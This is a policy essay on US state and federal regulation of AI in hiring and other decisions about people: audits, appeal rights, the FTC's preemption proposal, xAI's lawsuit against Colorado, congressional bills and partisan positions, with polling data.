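An audit rule lets an organisation start using a tool, then requires it to pay an outsider to test the tool at intervals. New York City's experience suggests that a better version would need to cover employers regardless of how they describe their own process, have them publish the results in a single place, and prevent auditors from passing random numbers off as test data. In a related field, California has become the first state to certify independent organisations to verify AI companies' safety claims, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

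Certification would not remove an auditor's interest in keeping a client. More fundamentally, most audits test only the tool, but the outcome for an applicant depends on both the tool and the recruiter. An auditor therefore needs the log of final decisions as well as the tool's scores.

### Records and a right of appeal

California and Colorado give rights to the person affected. In California, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business must tell people about a covered tool by the time it collects the information the tool will process. It must then either let them opt out and decide by another method, or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. People can also ask for the tool's output and how the business used it.

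In Colorado, someone who has received an adverse decision can correct factual errors but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the software recorded an applicant's seven years of experience as two and gave her a match score of 2 out of 5, she could have the years corrected but would have no right to a different score.

California's right has a large exception. An employer does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses a tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. In effect, the employer can either prove that its tool is fit or let people contest it. That choice seems sensible, but the employer is the first to judge whether its own proof is good enough.

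Rights of appeal help people whose files contain an obvious mistake. They do little about a pattern across many decisions, because a woman who is told why she was marked down still does not know how many other women were.

### Liability under existing law

Some politicians and businesses would rather rely on laws that already forbid discrimination, fraud and negligence. Colorado has moved some way towards this. Its 2026 act dropped the 2024 law's duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk, and Arnold & Porter notes that the act relies on existing state discrimination laws instead of a new duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". In October 2026, Connecticut made explicit that using an automated system is no defence to a discrimination claim, Mills reports.

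Two advantages of this approach are that nobody has to define AI or decide how much of a decision a person made, and that it costs nothing where a tool does no harm. A continuing case shows how far old laws can reach. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday itself, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim.

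But Mobley could sue because he knew whose software the employers used. Many applicants don't know this, and a law enforced only through lawsuits gives employers a reason not to tell them. Requiring employers to keep records would solve part of the problem at little cost. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, but they did not add an audit requirement or a right of appeal.

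### Bans for some uses

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits.

A ban is easy to explain and requires no evidence about a reviewer's state of mind, unless legislators add an exception that depends on it. The EU's ban on crime prediction exempts software that supports a person's assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts. A police force could argue that a risk score merely supported an officer's suspicion. An outright ban avoids this argument but gives up the tool's benefits. If a legislature had banned AI from reading mammograms because early versions were unreliable, the Swedish trial could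 not have found the extra cancers. Bans are easier to defend where nobody can test the claim behind a tool, as with software that purports to judge an applicant's honesty from her face.

### The Trump administration's case against state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He opposed what he called excessive state regulation, arguing that fifty sets of rules are harder to comply with than one, especially for start-ups, that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws regulate business outside the state's borders.

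The two sets of rules that begin in January give the first argument some support. Zweifel-Keegan points out that Colorado covers insurance and public benefits while California does not, and the two states require notices at different times. A company that operates in both has to compare every definition, and this fixed cost weighs most on small firms. The case for replacing state rules with a national one is much stronger, though, if it also covers decisions about people.

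Trump cited Colorado's 2024 law as his example of ideological bias, saying it might force models to produce false results to avoid affecting protected groups differently. Accuracy and equal results can conflict. When Blattner and colleagues constrained a credit model, the gap in approval rates almost disappeared but the predictions became less accurate. However, "false" is a strong word for a different estimate of who will repay. Accuracy and equal results also don't always conflict. Avery and colleagues found that an AI's interview scores predicted careers better than recruiters' scores did and would have put more women on the shortlist.

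The argument about borders is legally the weakest of the three. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump's order put pressure on states in other ways. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and make states that have them ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order also called for a bill that would override conflicting state laws but spare otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and a state government's own purchase and use of AI. Green's proposal concerns government agencies, so a state could probably adopt it even if Congress passed such a bill.

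### Can a federal agency override Colorado's law?

The order told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". In July 2026 the FTC issued its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal scheme. The FTC reasons that customers expect a model to aim at accuracy, so a company that steers the model's outputs towards another goal may deceive them, even if it does so to obey a state law.

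The Commission concedes that a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. This weakens the argument for overriding Colorado's law, because a vendor can obey both laws if it can tell employers that it adjusted its scores to reduce a gap between groups. The proposal also refers to Colorado's "recently revised" act, which mostly requires notices, corrections and reviews, none of which change what the software recommends.

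Critics on the left immediately objected to the proposal. In its comments to the Commission, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) called it a "thinly veiled attempt to preempt state law" and raised concerns about free speech. EPIC (2026) argued that the government must go through Congress to displace state laws. EFF (2026), writing with allied groups, objected that the Commission would decide which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that vague rules would let officials privately pressure developers.

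*US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (Miller and Whitford, 2026) found that even supporters of overriding state laws worried about free speech or doubted that the FTC's plan would work. The International Center for Law and Economics, a free-market institute, complained that the proposal "offers little practical guidance" and might reach speech that the Constitution strongly protects, according to Paubox's *FTC considers policing ideological bias in AI*. If a model's output is its developer's speech, the First Amendment may make it as hard for a federal agency to regulate the output's accuracy as for Colorado to regulate its fairness.

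### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. It asked a federal court to strike down the 2024 law, arguing among other things that the law infringed developers' right to free speech. About two weeks later the federal government moved to join the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the administration's first step in court to limit states' power over AI.

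Citing the constitution's guarantee of equal protection, the Justice Department (2026) objected that the law made companies prevent unintentional differences in results between races or sexes, yet exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's Civil Rights Division, said the law made companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

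A company that fears liability whenever groups get different results may quietly adjust scores by race, which federal employment law has forbidden for test scores since 1991. But employers have lawful ways to narrow a gap. For example, they can drop a criterion that does not predict good work, such as having played lacrosse, without looking at anyone's race. The 2024 law also required companies to take reasonable care and did not require identical results across groups.

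xAI's free-speech claim would matter more for the future, because it could apply to any law that requires developers to change or disclose what their models produce. It seems stronger for a chatbot that discusses politics than for a score sent privately to an employer. In a 1985 defamation case, the Supreme Court gave a credit report less protection than speech on public matters, partly because it went to only a few subscribers.

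No judge has ruled on these claims. On 27 April the parties got an order suspending the case while Colorado rewrote its law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI, but the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) is not limited to one company. Weiser may not open an investigation or otherwise enforce the 2024 law, or any replacement passed in the same session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

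This favors companies more than an ordinary pause would. If the judge rules on 1 March 2027, the order, read literally, would stop Weiser from ever pursuing violations between 1 January and 15 March, and nobody else can enforce the new act's duties. An employer that sent no disclosures in those ten weeks would face no penalty under the act.

xAI has 28 days from the "final adoption" of Colorado's rules to ask for the injunction. If the period began when Weiser adopted them on 19 November, it ends on 17 December, though it may start later because the rules were not yet final in early December. The order allows xAI to amend its complaint, and it will probably need to. The federal government's main complaint was about a duty that the new act no longer contains.

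### What Congress might put in place of state laws

Bills to override state AI laws have become more detailed since the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that called for overriding state rules on AI safety and discrimination. The technology industry and venture capitalists praised the framework, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) points out that it conflicts with laws in both Democratic and Republican states.

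In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would require the largest developers to be audited twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that trade unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it.

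The draft House bill would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. An employer's duty to tell a job applicant about a score would probably survive, because it concerns the use of a model. Colorado's requirement that developers give employers technical documents is less certain to survive.

In September Senate negotiators were working on another draft, which would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Both proposals mainly address the dangers of the most powerful models. If Congress overrode state rules on hiring and lending as part of such a bargain, people rejected for a job or loan would lose their right to an explanation, though they would gain protection from catastrophes.

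### Republicans who want their own limits

Many state Republicans do not want Washington to decide AI policy for them. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports on a letter from 50 Republican state lawmakers defending their right to legislate. One of them, Thad Claggett of Ohio, said that Congress struggles to deal with new technology and that "we are very interested in protecting our people". This is a traditional conservative argument for federalism, and Congress's failure to pass a general AI law is good evidence for it.

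These Republicans have gone furthest in health insurance. A 2025 Texas law forbids firms that review treatment for insurers from letting an automated system make an adverse decision, even in part. A Republican-sponsored law in Arizona requires a medical director to review denials personally and use independent medical judgment. Democrats in California adopted a similar rule for denials of care in 2024.

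These laws leave some of the old difficulties in place. Arizona will have to prove what "independent" judgment means in practice. The Texas law still allows software to do administrative work, so an insurer could argue, as UnitedHealth does, that its program only helps staff to plan. (Patients in private Medicare plans may gain nothing from either law, since federal rules override much state regulation there.)

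Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would go further than many Democrats in letting people sue AI developers. In 2025, he and Democratic Senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill to treat AI systems as products, so that people harmed by them could sue the developer. Hawley and the White House both present themselves as defenders of ordinary Americans, but they disagree about whether the main threat comes from the companies, as he believes, or from regulators.

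### Free-market institutes and business groups

In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" during which governments would rely on existing laws instead of writing new AI rules. He and others who share this view argue that a rule written for today's software may soon be out of date, and that large companies can cope with mistaken rules better than their smaller competitors can. They can cite Colorado's 2024 law, which legislators replaced before it applied.

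They also cite a 2022 study of privacy law, in which Rebecca Janßen and colleagues estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave and halved the arrival of new ones. This is evidence that compliance can discourage small developers, though many of the apps had few users, and an error in a hiring tool can do more harm than an error in a game. Governments would also learn little about hidden advice during the learning period if nobody had to keep records of it.

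Business groups tend to make more modest requests because their members have to plan around whatever passes. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw accepted that Colorado would regulate AI-assisted decisions and argued over the details. He objected to the presumption of influence and wanted companies to disclose the categories of data behind a score but not the score itself. He also asked the state to exempt tools that only apply fixed criteria set by people, such as a minimum income. Anyone can check a published cut-off, so this exemption has some merit, provided the criteria are not themselves scores from an opaque model.

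Weiser's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw replied that such a promise does not bind anyone later. This is a fair point, and civil-rights groups could make it too, since a future attorney general could also enforce the law less than Weiser's office promised. Technology, banking and other business groups made similar complaints about the timetable in October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

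### Democrats for and against new duties

The most ambitious federal bills on algorithms have come from Democrats. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 and have revised it several times since. It would require large companies to assess the effects of automated systems on decisions about jobs, credit, housing and similar matters, and to report summaries to the FTC. The bill's weakness is that companies would assess themselves. It covers any system whose result serves as a basis for a decision, so a company could not avoid the requirements by adding a recruiter to the process.

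Senator Edward Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in 2024, would require independent evaluations before and after a company uses a system for important decisions. It would forbid discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination, and let people sue. Supporters can point to the pymetrics records, in which the pooled figures were acceptable and did not show the adverse impact in particular jobs. An employer could miss such a pattern without meaning any harm, which is the best reason to require employers to look for it.

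Democrats who govern states have often been more cautious. Jared Polis wanted Colorado's law to be lighter well before Trump attacked it. He signed it in 2024 but publicly invited legislators to revise it. According to the Denver newspaper Westword, his spokesperson said in May 2025 that he supported the House Republicans' moratorium on state AI laws. LexBlog attributes the substance of the 2026 rewrite mainly to business pressure and the governor's working group, and its speed to the federal campaign.

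Weiser, another Democrat, takes a middle position. According to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025), he told congressional leaders that he was dismayed by the threat to withhold federal money from Colorado, but admitted that the state's law had a lot of room for improvement. He then agreed to suspend enforcement of the law, wrote rules for its replacement and adopted a broad presumption of influence.

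### Civil-rights groups and trade unions

The civil-rights and privacy groups that opposed the FTC's proposal want states to stay free to act because they do not expect Congress to act soon. EPIC lists employment discrimination among the harms that led states to legislate. These groups also distrust rules that an employer can escape by describing its process differently, as EPIC said in Colorado. The best evidence for this worry is that many New York employers had no published audit, though some may have been exempt.

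The groups differ in emphasis. EFF has long defended software as speech, and its comments on the FTC rest partly on that principle. xAI may one day use the same principle against groups that want strict duties on discriminatory models. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, foresaw the conflict with Washington. He thought Colorado's original law would probably fail a federal review of whether state rules unduly restrict innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights*.

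Trade unions are more concerned with a manager's power to act on a score than with the score's quality. The California Labor Federation backed the "No Robo Bosses Act", a 2025 bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. When software was the main basis for such a decision, a person would have had to check other evidence. A worker facing dismissal has more to lose than a job applicant, and she has a work record that a reviewer can examine. The Houston teachers' case supports the unions' view, because the district threatened teachers' jobs using scores it could not have verified.

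The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. He objected that its notice requirements were unfocused and would apply even to harmless tools. A narrower bill could have kept the review of dismissals and dropped the notices about scheduling software.

### What voters say

Polls show much less partisan disagreement about AI than the lawsuits and executive orders suggest. The Pew Research Center asked, in separate surveys, whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited or more concerned, and whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Gallup had people choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. All three surveys date from spring and early summer 2025.

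| Answer | Sample | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 5,023 adults | 50% | 51% |
| Keep the rules, even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | 3,128 adults | 79% | 88% |
| Trust the country to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | 3,605 adults | 54% | 36% |

The last row may mostly reflect which party held the White House. People can easily say they support "rules" when the question names no particular rule or cost, so the Gallup result does not mean that 79% of Republicans would support Colorado's act.

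In December 2022, Pew asked 11,004 US adults about employers' use of AI in hiring. Only 7% favoured letting AI make the final decision, and 71% were opposed. Opposition fell to 41% for AI reviewing applications, with 28% in favour. People evidently see a large difference between advice and a decision, but Wilson's hiring experiment suggests that the difference can be small in practice.

Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, asked 2,022 adults in 2024 to imagine that a company had used an algorithm to decide whether to interview them. Of these, 83% would want to know what information about them the algorithm had used, and 91% would want a way to correct mistakes. Colorado's act now grants similar rights.

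### Where left and right agree

The clearest agreement is that a machine should not make the final decision on matters such as medical care. The insurance laws of Texas, Arizona and California all reserve some part of that decision for a person. Many businesses accept the principle too, and Crenshaw treats human review as a protection that Colorado should encourage. But Green's evidence counts most strongly against this safeguard. Politicians can promise a human decision without offending anyone or saying how much time the person will have to make it.

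Distrust of secret scores also crosses party lines. In 2019, Idaho, one of the most Republican states, passed a law that opens the records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection and bars developers from citing trade secrecy to stop defendants from examining their scores. Conservatives and progressives who support such laws both want to see how the scores work, though conservatives tend to worry about unaccountable government and progressives more about race and poverty.

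Rules on discrimination divide the parties most sharply. Republicans in Washington think a law against unequal results makes companies count people by race. Democratic sponsors and civil-rights groups think unequal results are often the only sign of discrimination an outsider can detect, especially when the model is secret. Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'* reports that David Sacks, as White House AI czar, objected that Colorado had made an AI model's disparate impact illegal and had not confined liability to the business that makes the decision. Yet the developer is often the only company that could find the cause of unequal results. A possible compromise would require companies to measure and explain differences without making every difference unlawful, but this would satisfy neither side completely.

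States' power to regulate AI divides Republicans more than it divides the two parties. The Senate's vote on the moratorium and the letter from state lawmakers both went against the White House's position. Most Democrats now defend state laws, though Polis is an exception. However, Democrats' accountability bills would create national duties.

The dispute over private lawsuits is largely about money and staff. Civil-rights groups and unions point out that an attorney general can investigate only a few companies, and Colorado's legislature budgeted for less than half of one full-time position. Business groups fear lawsuits over technical mistakes. Their best example is Illinois's law on biometric data, under which the restaurant chain White Castle said it might owe more than $17 billion for scanning employees' fingerprints without proper consent. Illinois limited the damages in 2024 but kept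 the right to sue. A similar limit might make private enforcement of AI laws more acceptable to businesses, since they object mainly to the size of the awards.
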